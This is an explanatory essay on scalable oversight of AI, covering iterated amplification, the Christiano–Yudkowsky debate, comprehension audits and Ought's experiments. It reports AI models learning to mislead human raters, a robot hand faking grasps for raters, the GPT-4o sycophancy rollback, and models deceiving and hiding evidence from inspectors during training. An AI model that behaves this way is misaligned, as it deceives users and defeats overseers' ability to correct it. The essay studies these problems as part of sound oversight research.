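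In the discussion of another post from the same week, Dai described a situation that nothing in human experience has prepared us for. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you switch it off? Does it matter if you save the game first but never intend to resume it? What if another computer is running an identical copy? Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if the creatures don't matter, you may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good elsewhere.

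Dai concluded that people can't rely on gut feelings in situations like this and need to reflect. A commenter thought reflection was the greater danger, because it can lead people to a grand theory of society in which a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, and they would object to that by instinct. Dai later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other.

Dai's proposed remedy was to give the AI the ultimate goal of doing what idealized people would want after thinking in a safe and supportive environment. The AI would learn from real people only to find out what the idealized ones would conclude. If the real overseers' values became corrupted, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them. But the same goal gives the AI grounds for ignoring a sane overseer, even though continual feedback was supposed to let people correct a system that had misunderstood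 them.

Shah hoped to deal with the problem by training the people who supervise AI, partly because this would make the technical work much easier. Christiano replied that the people who train a system to reason in helpful ways have a different role from the users whose wishes it serves. Developers can carefully choose and prepare the trainers, but trained supervisors can't take the users' place. For users, Christiano suggested building AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and changing institutions and default settings so that technology is less likely to corrupt their values.

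All of this rested on thought experiments. Dai later called for research into how much of a problem it is in practice.

### Which mistakes better methods can fix

Researchers know more about overseers' everyday mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems with human feedback into tractable ones, which developers could deal with by using the same method more skillfully, and fundamental ones, which would take a different method to solve.

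The tractable group included lapses caused by haste, boredom or carelessness, as well as missing information. In one experiment, people watched a flat image of a robotic hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. Because the raters couldn't see the difference, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, where it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

Casper and colleagues classed two problems with human judgement as fundamental. The first is that people judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. In an experiment they cited, people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. The second is that people can be misled. A system that learns from approval is rewarded for anything that raises approval, including sounding confident when it is wrong.

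Casper and colleagues described the division between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and problems of missing information illustrate this. A second camera would have shown that the robotic hand was not grasping the object, but reading a novel more closely would not reveal that it was copied. When only the system has the information, the problem looks closer to fundamental.

They also noted that different raters can make the same mistakes, which limits what developers can gain by hiring more of them. If three people each judge an answer wrongly 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 22% of the time. If a confident tone misleads all three on the same answers, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

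### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported an experiment on whether models learn to exploit such mistakes during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained a model on two tasks whose answers they could check, questions about long passages of text and programming problems. People then judged the model's answers from before and after training, with three to ten minutes for each. The researchers measured the false positive rate, or how often people accepted a wrong answer. To make the comparison fair, they included only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. After training, the rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

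These figures now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code, which they concluded had made the training unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They cautioned that their own results were not comprehensive, and in a longer post under the same title they said they did not question that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The incentive still exists in theory, but this experiment is poor evidence of how strongly models respond to it.

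A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found a large effect in a simpler setting, a simulated online shop where an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has information about the products' features. In different cases, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the feature out of its information. They compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

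| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant recommended the feature most of the time whether or not it was there. Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the truth or had stopped reporting it. They asked it multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability *p* that it gave to each statement, and compared this with *y*, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said that it was false. They defined a "Bullshit Index" from the correlation *r* between the two:

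index = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

An index near 1 means the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. The index is near 0 for a consistently honest model and also for a consistent liar, whose claims reliably contradict its beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that the training changed the model's beliefs much less than its tendency to report them.

This is a small example of the informed oversight problem. A customer with the product information could have answered the question in seconds, but only the assistant had that information. The assistant might have learned something quite different from ratings collected a week after delivery. Because the researchers used small models and designed the scenarios so that the truth would often disappoint the customer, the percentages don't measure how often commercial assistants mislead people.

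A related problem arose in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

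OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's automated tests had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Nothing was hidden from the users who gave the ratings, and they needed no expertise to know what they liked. But their ratings measured only whether they liked an answer, and people can like answers that are bad for them.

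### Making people show that they understand

AI companies now face Christiano's dilemma in their own research. Bodkin and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quoted the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They consider it meaningless for people to approve AI-written work they don't understand.

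They proposed *comprehension audits*, which test the people responsible for a piece of research instead of the research itself. Independent auditors choose and study a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They then call in the team at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defense. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. Each important aspect must have at least one team member who can explain it, but no single person has to know everything.

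If the team fails, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would be suspended from releasing anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The auditors would not blame individuals, partly to give people less reason to bluff.

The company wouldn't have to audit everything. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one failure is:

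1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing its understanding of its own research, but they will probably miss an isolated piece of work that nobody understands. Auditors would look for that kind of work by following warning signs, such as large changes that reviewers approved with hardly any comment.

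Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of its original level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes probably involved AI too, since programmers often leave no trace of using it. The drop suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line. It doesn't show whether they could have understood the code if they had tried, which an audit would test.

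No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. The proposal also exempts the part of AI research people understand least, because teams don't have to explain a trained model's inner workings, or the root causes of its behavior, any better than the rest of the industry can. A stricter standard would fail everyone, but a team could pass this one by explaining its code perfectly while having little idea why the resulting model behaves as it does. Explaining a design is also easier than spotting what is wrong with it.

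The audits would make Christiano's minimum a rule for the work they do cover. If an AI made a discovery that nobody on the team could explain, the company would have to stop using it, however good it was. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that loss until someone makes a strong case that AI research is safe without human oversight.

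## How did amplification respond to these doubts?

One way to deal with a limited overseer is to refuse any work that people can't explain. Another is to make the overseer more capable, which Christiano suggested in December 2014, the same month he introduced Hugh and Arthur. In his proposal, Hugh can ask Arthur for help when rating one of Arthur's actions.

Christiano reasoned that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one that is slightly smarter. The smarter agent can then help oversee the next, and so on until progress is limited by the available technology rather than by the overseer. His essay on approval-directed agents had already proposed the same plan of starting with simple agents and simple overseers and scaling up both in parallel. The early overseers would only have to approve of moving to more powerful ones and recognize which changes were improvements.

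This idea grew into *iterated amplification*, which alternates between two steps. *Amplification* makes an overseer more capable by letting them delegate parts of a question to AI assistants. *Distillation* trains a single fast model to reproduce what the slower, amplified overseer does.

### Which came first

The worries about overseers, the first responses to them and amplification itself all predate Shah's January 2019 essay. The apathetic Hugh and the Hugh who approves of things he doesn't understand both appeared in the 2014 essay. Counterfactual oversight followed, as a way around slow and expensive human judgement. In 2016 Christiano wrote about adequate oversight, Amodei and colleagues named the problem of scalable oversight, and jessicat wrote about informed oversight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first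 experiments on amplification in October 2018, three months before Shah's essay.

Some of the influence is documented. Christiano republished his 2014 essay in a series on iterated amplification, among the pieces on the intuitions behind the method. Shah's essay used the idea of narrow value learning and mentioned recursive reward modelling, a method related to amplification.

Other links are inferences. The amplification paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only for its warning that a system can go badly wrong by optimizing a rough stand-in for what people want. The earlier work on scalable oversight probably mattered too, because Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. There is much less reason to think that doubts about attention shaped the method. The amplification paper discusses reducing the burden on the human expert, but not whether the expert might get bored.

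### One round of amplification

Suppose the person who keeps the family's accounts has 15 minutes to decide whether to move its pension to a new provider, and the contract is 100 pages long. Christiano and colleagues call the person *H* and the current model *X*, and write Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for the person working with several copies of the model.

The account keeper starts by asking a copy of *X* a smaller question, such as what the charges will add up to over 20 years. They read the answer, ask another copy how safe the provider is, and carry on until they can answer the original question, without ever having to read the whole contract. This relaxes the assumption of competence, because someone who couldn't judge the contract alone may still be able to ask useful questions about it and combine the answers.

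Amplification still relies on the assumption about human overseers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says people must be able to break a task into clear smaller parts, for example by dividing the defense of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two. They must also be able to do the smallest tasks themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

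Dividing a question well can take specialist knowledge. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders warned that one natural-seeming way to divide the question "What action does the user want me to take?" is not *corrigible*, meaning that it doesn't keep people able to correct the system. This division asks first what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. The first subquestion requires the complete account of human values that narrow value learning was supposed to make unnecessary, and the answer then determines what the system does.

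Software records each subquestion the account keeper asks and each answer they give. A second model, *H*′, learns from these records to imitate the account keeper. *H*′ then works through many more questions with help from *X* and without the account keeper. This relaxes the assumption of pace and uses much less of the oversight budget. But *H*′ has to predict how the account keeper would respond to answers from *X*, and those answers change as *X* improves. The account keeper therefore has to supply examples throughout training, just as the raters in Pong had to keep comparing clips while the agent improved.

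In the distillation step, *X* learns to give the same final answers without asking subquestions. The finished model can answer at machine speed without human involvement. OpenAI described the end result as a totally automated system, although Christiano also imagined continuing to train on the problems a system encounters in use, which would require a person again.

The cycle then repeats. At first *X* answers at random, so the account keeper gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. *X* learns to answer those. The account keeper can now use them as building blocks for slightly harder questions, which *X* learns next. If delegation adds *a* to the system's ability in each round and imperfect copying takes away *d*, then after *n* rounds:

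ability = starting ability + *n* × (*a* − *d*)

The method works as long as *a* stays larger than *d*. Christiano and colleagues stressed that the help can be very inefficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them. They also expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a team of people, because the copies can work one after another and don't have conflicting interests.

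Amplification is still continual feedback in that nobody ever writes down a goal. To decide about the pension, the account keeper has to weigh lower charges against a safer provider, and *X* learns that value judgement along with the facts.

All of these steps still assume that the account keeper pays attention. If the account keeper gets tired and starts accepting whatever the copies of *X* tell them, *H*′ will learn to do the same. *X* will then learn from the results, and the account keeper will rely on that *X* in the next round.

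### A thousand people for one answer

People could do all of this without AI, but it would take far too long. Suppose each person spends 15 minutes on a question and delegates ten subquestions to other people, who do the same, three levels deep. The number of sessions is:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

At 15 minutes per session, one answer takes about 278 hours. If a trained model answers the ten subquestions instead, a round takes one session, no matter how many levels of delegation the model learned in earlier rounds.

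This is the time needed for one answer, and a model needs many answers to learn from. Suppose it needs 10,000 in each of four rounds, one round for each level of the tree. Collecting them would take 10,000 hours, while collecting 10,000 answers from the full tree of people would take nearly 2.8 million. Amplification would save most of the human time in this example, but it would still require about five years of full-time work from one person.

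Christiano called the tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name is recursive because each person in the tree can consult people who have a tree of their own. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explained that amplification would produce exactly HCH if the model could learn to predict perfectly, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real training can only approximate HCH, but the tree is still useful for thinking about what the method aims to produce, since a plan to imitate HCH is only as good as HCH.

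Opinions differ on how much such a tree of people could do. Christiano once guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and a day for each could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. That would take more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. He added that most people were less optimistic. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* calls the claim that such a tree could do any task we care about the *factored cognition hypothesis*, and describes it as controversial. Many people suspect that thinking sometimes requires one person to hold a lot of context, or to have an intuition that many people working in a hurry couldn't reproduce.

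### What stood in for the human

The 2018 experiments tested whether the training process works at all. Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. One resembles a row of 64 lockers, each containing a slip with the number of the next locker to open. One question might be which locker you reach if you start at locker 5 and follow the slips 40 times.

This question is easy to split in half. You first work out where 20 steps from locker 5 lead. If the answer is locker 17, you then work out where 20 steps from locker 17 lead, which answers the original question. Each half splits in the same way, until each remaining question can be answered by looking at a single slip. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

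A short hand-written program stood in for the human. It knew how to split each kind of question, and it never saw all the slips at once. Over all of training, the researchers called this program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, and the model *H*′ imitated it the rest of the time. For comparison, they trained models directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification was at worst modestly slower than this direct training and used about twice as much computation per question, although it never saw a correct answer to any question that needed splitting.

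These results support the claims that training can succeed even when the model is copying a target that keeps changing, and that learning to divide a problem can take about a thousandth as many examples as learning to solve it. Christiano and colleagues expected this difference to carry over to realistic tasks, but also expected those tasks to need many more examples than the puzzles. If a person had spent 15 minutes on each of the program's turns, even the puzzles would have taken 1,500 to 6,000 hours.

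The experiments provided no evidence about real overseers, because a program took the overseer's place. It could not get bored, was always available and always had a correct way to divide the question. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their results did not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI explained that using an actual human "introduces complications" and that it planned to do so later. The researchers could also check every answer, which nobody can do for the tasks amplification is meant for. Their paper's main example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where it might take ten years to find out how well a design works.

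In the puzzle experiments, the model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system, in turn, was a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers to produce one. These losses need watching, though in the experiments they stayed small enough for training to succeed.

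### When small errors add up

A large tree of people might not produce a correct answer even if each person rarely makes a mistake. Suppose each of the 1,111 people in the earlier example makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.99^1,111, or about 1 in 70,000. If three people answer each question, their mistakes are independent, and the majority answer is used, the chance rises to about 72%, but this takes three times as much work.

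Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried about a worse kind of error. He wrote down his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them that May in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. He found one part of the idea exciting. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as that person, whereas a system trained to win the person's approval might not be. But real imitations are inexact, and amplification needs imitations of groups of imitations. He saw no reason to assume that these would keep the original person's good intentions.

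Yudkowsky thought that whether to trust a copy of Christiano depended on how it differed from the original. If it behaved exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligently, he would still mostly trust it. If all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, it could differ in any way that people fail to notice. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Making the copy exact wouldn't solve the problem either, because he expected that to require a system smarter than the person. Even a human, who is much smarter than a pocket calculator, can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

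Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", but he wanted them not to start working against people, even if they were much less competent than the original. For this he relied on solving informed oversight and on methods for finding the situations in which a system would behave worst. He wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

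This was a significant concession, because it means that amplification alone doesn't make an overseer competent.

### Can a crowd understand what none of its members do?

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could divide up every kind of thinking. He imagined a chain of clever people who each start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work when that day ends. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that builds on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. They could follow instructions for a larger calculation, but none of them would understand what it was doing.

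In that case, he argued, their good intentions wouldn't help. He compared them to the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese without understanding a word. The room as a whole may speak Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, a bureaucracy of decent people could build something harmful if none of them understood what their combined work would produce.

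Christiano replied that his argument had never been that good parts make a good whole. He wrote that systems turn against people because something in them is searching hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to begin with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification would fail if they had to do so to become more capable. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how often that would be necessary, and he proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

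Another critic imagined a scientist who needs a week to absorb what earlier scientists in the chain have worked out, and who runs out of time before adding anything. Christiano answered that people can divide up any knowledge they can state formally, and that intuition mostly lets them reach the same conclusions faster. The tree can be slow because nobody ever runs the whole of it. He admitted that some skills exist only as habits in one person's brain, and that these would be lost and the rest of the tree would have to relearn them from scratch.

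The two men also disagreed about cost. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan, developers would train a million different predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one was honest, and test them against real people whenever they disagreed. Suppose a dishonest predictor shifts just one millionth of its probability onto harmful messages. Each observation of a real person then counts against it only very slightly. After a million observations, its credibility relative to an honest predictor has fallen to:

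(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Yudkowsky calculated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million observations, or 14 million to allow for some dishonest predictors getting lucky. If each observation is a person thinking for a day, 14 million observations would take about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano believed that a mathematical trick could reduce this to a small number of observations for each bad predictor. He had in any case become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors and had turned to ways of looking inside a model. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the plan.

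Yudkowsky concluded that amplification couldn't produce a safe and powerful AI unless its developers already had one, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties and called them legitimate, but he thought other approaches to alignment faced most of the same problems. Neither had any evidence from people working in the kind of tree that amplification described.

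### Checking the model between rounds

Two years later, Hubinger described a version of amplification that builds a check into training. He was concerned that a model might give the right answers during training while pursuing some other aim. The model still learns to imitate a person who has access to the model. Whenever this target changes, the person also inspects the model for signs of deception or other catastrophic behavior, with help from its previous version. The person uses tools that reveal what is happening inside the model and inputs designed to make it misbehave. Hubinger called this *intermittent oversight*.

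Amplification needs its overseer present less often than a system in which a person approves every step. The overseer doesn't even have to answer all the training questions, because the model can answer a fixed share of them, or those where it is confident. Staying attentive may also be easier, since occasional checks with a definite purpose are less monotonous than thousands of nearly identical approvals. But the checks require more competence. If the overseer misses a deception, it may never be caught, because a model that has begun to deceive may also begin to hide the evidence. Hubinger therefore wanted the checks to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appeared.

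The design guarantees that the overseer is at least as capable as anything the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger pointed out two gaps in that guarantee. The model may become more capable than the system it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and it has to do this for training to be practical. It may also be easier to hide a problem than to find it, so even a more capable overseer could miss one.

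He suggested that overseers might do better to check whether a model is *myopic*, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's consequences. Such a model has no reason to deceive anyone, and confirming that a model is myopic might be easier than proving that it is honest. Overseers would still need good tools for looking inside the model. If training tends to produce models that nobody can read, they might never pass the check, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

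Checks during training also don't address Shah's original concern. Even if an inspector establishes in March that a household assistant is honest, the assistant won't learn from that check about the family's divorce in June.

### The programme after 2018

Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before he moved to the Alignment Research Center. When he discussed his views on AXRP in December 2021, he was working there on ways to align future machine learning systems.

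By 2026 developers had adopted pieces of amplification, such as having models do some of the human raters' judging or read one another's output. These practices let a person oversee more work than they could alone, but they don't involve a person dividing a hard question into parts, or a new model learning from the result and assisting in the next round.

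## How much information can an overseer safely take in at once?

Amplification gives an overseer help with a hard question but doesn't specify how much the overseer should read. In the pension example, the account keeper could read any part of the contract and everything the copies of *X* wrote back, like the high-bandwidth overseer Saunders described in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. For his low-bandwidth overseer, both the original question and the helpers' answers must come from a fixed, finite set of inputs, and the overseer must pass anything longer to other copies without looking at it.

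Suppose the question is whether contract A costs more than contract B. A low-bandwidth account keeper sees only that question and two labels, and asks one copy for the yearly charge in contract A and another for the charge in contract B. Those copies split the contracts into sections for their helpers, who split the sections into lines for others, until somebody sees only "0.9% a year". The two numbers are passed back up to the account keeper, who compares them without anyone having read either contract in full.

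Saunders first thought about amplification with overseers who read freely, but later concluded that Christiano's hopes for the method rested mainly on low-bandwidth overseers. He warned that people might find amplification plausible because they pictured a person reading and thinking normally, and then become overconfident by counting Christiano's belief in a quite different version as further support.

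### Inputs that corrupt the reader

Christiano wanted the limit for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he considered how many copies of himself working together might go wrong. By chance, a copy might have a day when he wants destruction for its own sake. If that happened one day in a million, it would happen on about 1,100 of the more than a billion working days in the tree that Christiano once imagined. He thought a group could probably deal with this, because its other members would rarely be having such a day at the same time.

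Using more copies of the overseer doesn't protect against what Christiano called an *attack*, a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating. If an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade all ten when shown to ten copies. For example, a sales letter in the pension file might convince the account keeper that the family is better off not knowing about the charges. The account keeper's answers then go to other copies and can include the same argument. Saunders pointed out that the more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that at least one becomes corrupted. A model that has learned to imitate the account keeper would presumably respond to the letter the same way.

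Christiano and Saunders worried about inputs that would turn an overseer against the job, but neither gave a real example of a message that could do this to a careful overseer. Fraud is common, but its effect is usually weaker, because the victims still try to help their families and only misjudge how.

### How many inputs are safe?

*Security amplification* means combining many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano hoped to do this by breaking every question into simpler ones. If the complexity of questions too simple to split further (*k*⁰) is lower than the complexity of the simplest attack on one person (*k*ᴬ), the group can cut any question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on a person, and developers can repeat the process with groups of groups.

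To measure complexity, Christiano imagined someone asking him to produce questions at random, by any harmless method he could think of. If *µ*(*Q*) is the chance that he produces question *Q*, its complexity in bits is:

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *µ*(*Q*)

A question that comes up once in 1,000 tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. Half the tries would involve thinking of a question and then picking one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. Subquestions that many questions share therefore come up often and count as simple. For instance, people might ask when an event happened to learn whether it helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

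If each question leads to *N* subquestions, a subquestion counts as simpler than the original when nobody could guess the original from it with probability above 1/(2*N*). With 16 subquestions the limit is 1 in 32, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano was certain this was not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

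He then guessed how much a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist could safely read after a briefing on all the known dangers. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. In bits, the two figures are:

log₂(10⁸) ≈ 27

log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100

Saunders treated them as sizes for the set of permitted inputs and worked out roughly what an overseer could see:

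| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical text allows more words because readers can partly predict each word from the ones before it. Ten words are enough for the question "Which of these two charges is higher, 0.9% or 1.2%?" but leave little room for a sales pitch.

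The lower figure, 10⁸ questions, is also small enough to test. Christiano estimated that ten people, each producing a question every 30 seconds, would produce about two million a year, so 10⁸ would take 50 years. But he suspected that people who looked for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which reduces the search to between five years and about three weeks. Even at the fastest of these rates, the equivalent search for 10³⁰ questions would take 500 billion billion years.

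Small inputs protect individual readers but may not protect the tree of readers as a whole. One commenter objected that such a tree can carry out any computation, so a harmful input might take over the computation even if nobody in the tree reads anything persuasive. In a note added to an earlier essay, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but that splitting up inputs this way could not work on its own.

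### Replacing the overseer with a table

If an overseer can receive only finitely many inputs, developers could collect a response to each one in a table and would then no longer need the overseer. At Christiano's pace of 200,000 questions per person per year, 500 people could fill a table of 10⁸ entries in a year if each answer took only 30 seconds.

That would remove several of the burdens of continual feedback, since nobody would have to stay attentive, keep pace with the system or remain available for as long as it ran. But the table's answers would never change, so the system would again be like Shah's car without sensors unless the entries included instructions to find out what people want now.

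Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it, even though one version has a person in it. He concluded that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from humans. A high-bandwidth overseer who faces a strange moral question can read a summary and use their judgment, but the table must already contain a method for answering such questions.

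Christiano saw some advantage in this, because a small set of simple questions and answers that could generate all other reasoning would be much easier to analyze than a person. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core like this, and a 50% chance that it would use a messier one learned from people.

### Knowledge that depends on seeing the whole

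Wei Dai objected that people can't break some of their skills into smaller parts. Someone who has learned French by hearing and reading a lot of it can translate a sentence but can't state the rules they use. They have to see the whole sentence to use what they know. If ten copies of this translator each see only two words, they can't use most of their skill.

Christiano accepted the example but proposed to keep breaking tasks down. He expected translation quality to fall, and thought that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only recommend looking things up in a dictionary. He called the person in this position an "impoverished overseer".

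Recognizing a picture raises the same difficulty. A person can see at a glance that a photograph shows a cat, but a low-bandwidth overseer may look at only six pixels at a time, and it would take almost 11,000 such overseers to cover a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Christiano suggested working through statements about smaller and smaller regions. For example, the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, the left ear is pointy because two lines meet there at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel that someone can check. He tried this three times as a game between two people arguing about a picture, and came to believe that the honest player can win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that amplification could classify images.

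Three games are little evidence, and the honest player had an advantage that the tree would lack, having seen the cat and so knowing to point at the ears. The tree would have to find the ears without anyone having seen the picture, which may mean considering a vast number of possible statements about every region. Even if it reached the right answer, its process would be very different from human vision.

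Dai's more worrying suggestion was that helpfulness might be this kind of skill too. Suppose someone in the family writes, "We really ought to do something about that pension one of these days." A person who knows the family and reads the whole message would recognize a grumble, but copies that each see only a few words may take it as an instruction to do something about the pension. Dai saw no safe way to teach the system such judgment. Long passages might contain something that corrupts the human teachers, but teachers who read only fragments can't use the knowledge they are supposed to pass on.

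Christiano replied that a system that misreads a request has made a mistake but hasn't turned against its user. People can correct the mistake as long as the system doesn't interfere. The distinction is reasonable, but correction depends on somebody noticing the mistake, so part of the burden returns to the family.

### Could such an overseer compete?

A safe method is of limited use if developers can get much better results without it. Christiano defended low-bandwidth oversight by arguing that the overseer doesn't have to know things as long as the system learns to use outside sources, such as dictionaries, data and human experts, and stores what it learns. The simple core would only need to be able to use these sources safely. On this view, the tree could still produce good translations after losing its knowledge of French.

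Dai answered that the detour might be harder than the original task, because a model that translates by analyzing grammar and meaning first has to learn linguistics. At the time, machine learning could produce translations but could not do that kind of analysis, so an ordinary system trained on pairs of sentences would do better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't reach a skill through another skill that machines can't learn. Language models can now both translate and explain grammar, so the example is somewhat less convincing, though the general problem could recur with other skills.

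Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach after working through the low-bandwidth version, but he still saw a use for overseers who read freely. Developers could try some version of that immediately, and it might work for limited tasks and a limited time while researchers looked for something more secure. Success would also show that people can divide hard problems into parts, though the low-bandwidth version would require dividing them much further. If overseers who read freely couldn't manage even the first division, there would be no point in trying it with overseers who read ten words at a time.

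### Ten minutes each

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, set out to test that first division with people. Ought (2018) described *factored cognition* as splitting the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces for people who don't know the big picture. According to Ought's chief executive, Stuhlmüller, the early experiments were small, and the participants already knew the theory behind them.

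In a December update, Ought (2018) described two apps for these experiments. Mosaic made people work through questions and subquestions, as in amplification, while Relay let them divide up the work however they liked. One Relay participant's account appears with *Solving math problems by relay*. The participant sometimes opened a problem to find a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a definite task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the larger problem. Because the notes grew while the turns stayed the same length, the time limit came to restrict how much a participant could take in.

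### From dividing the work to dividing the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to divide up tasks to asking them to divide up the evaluation of finished answers, which it called *factored evaluation*. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explained that dividing any interesting task produced extremely large trees of work. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, people don't need to recreate that ability by dividing up the task, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Evaluation is also more useful for training than demonstrations are, because a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly also needs to know which of its imperfect attempts are better.

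In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to both experts and then to a new judge, who had to choose between their replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

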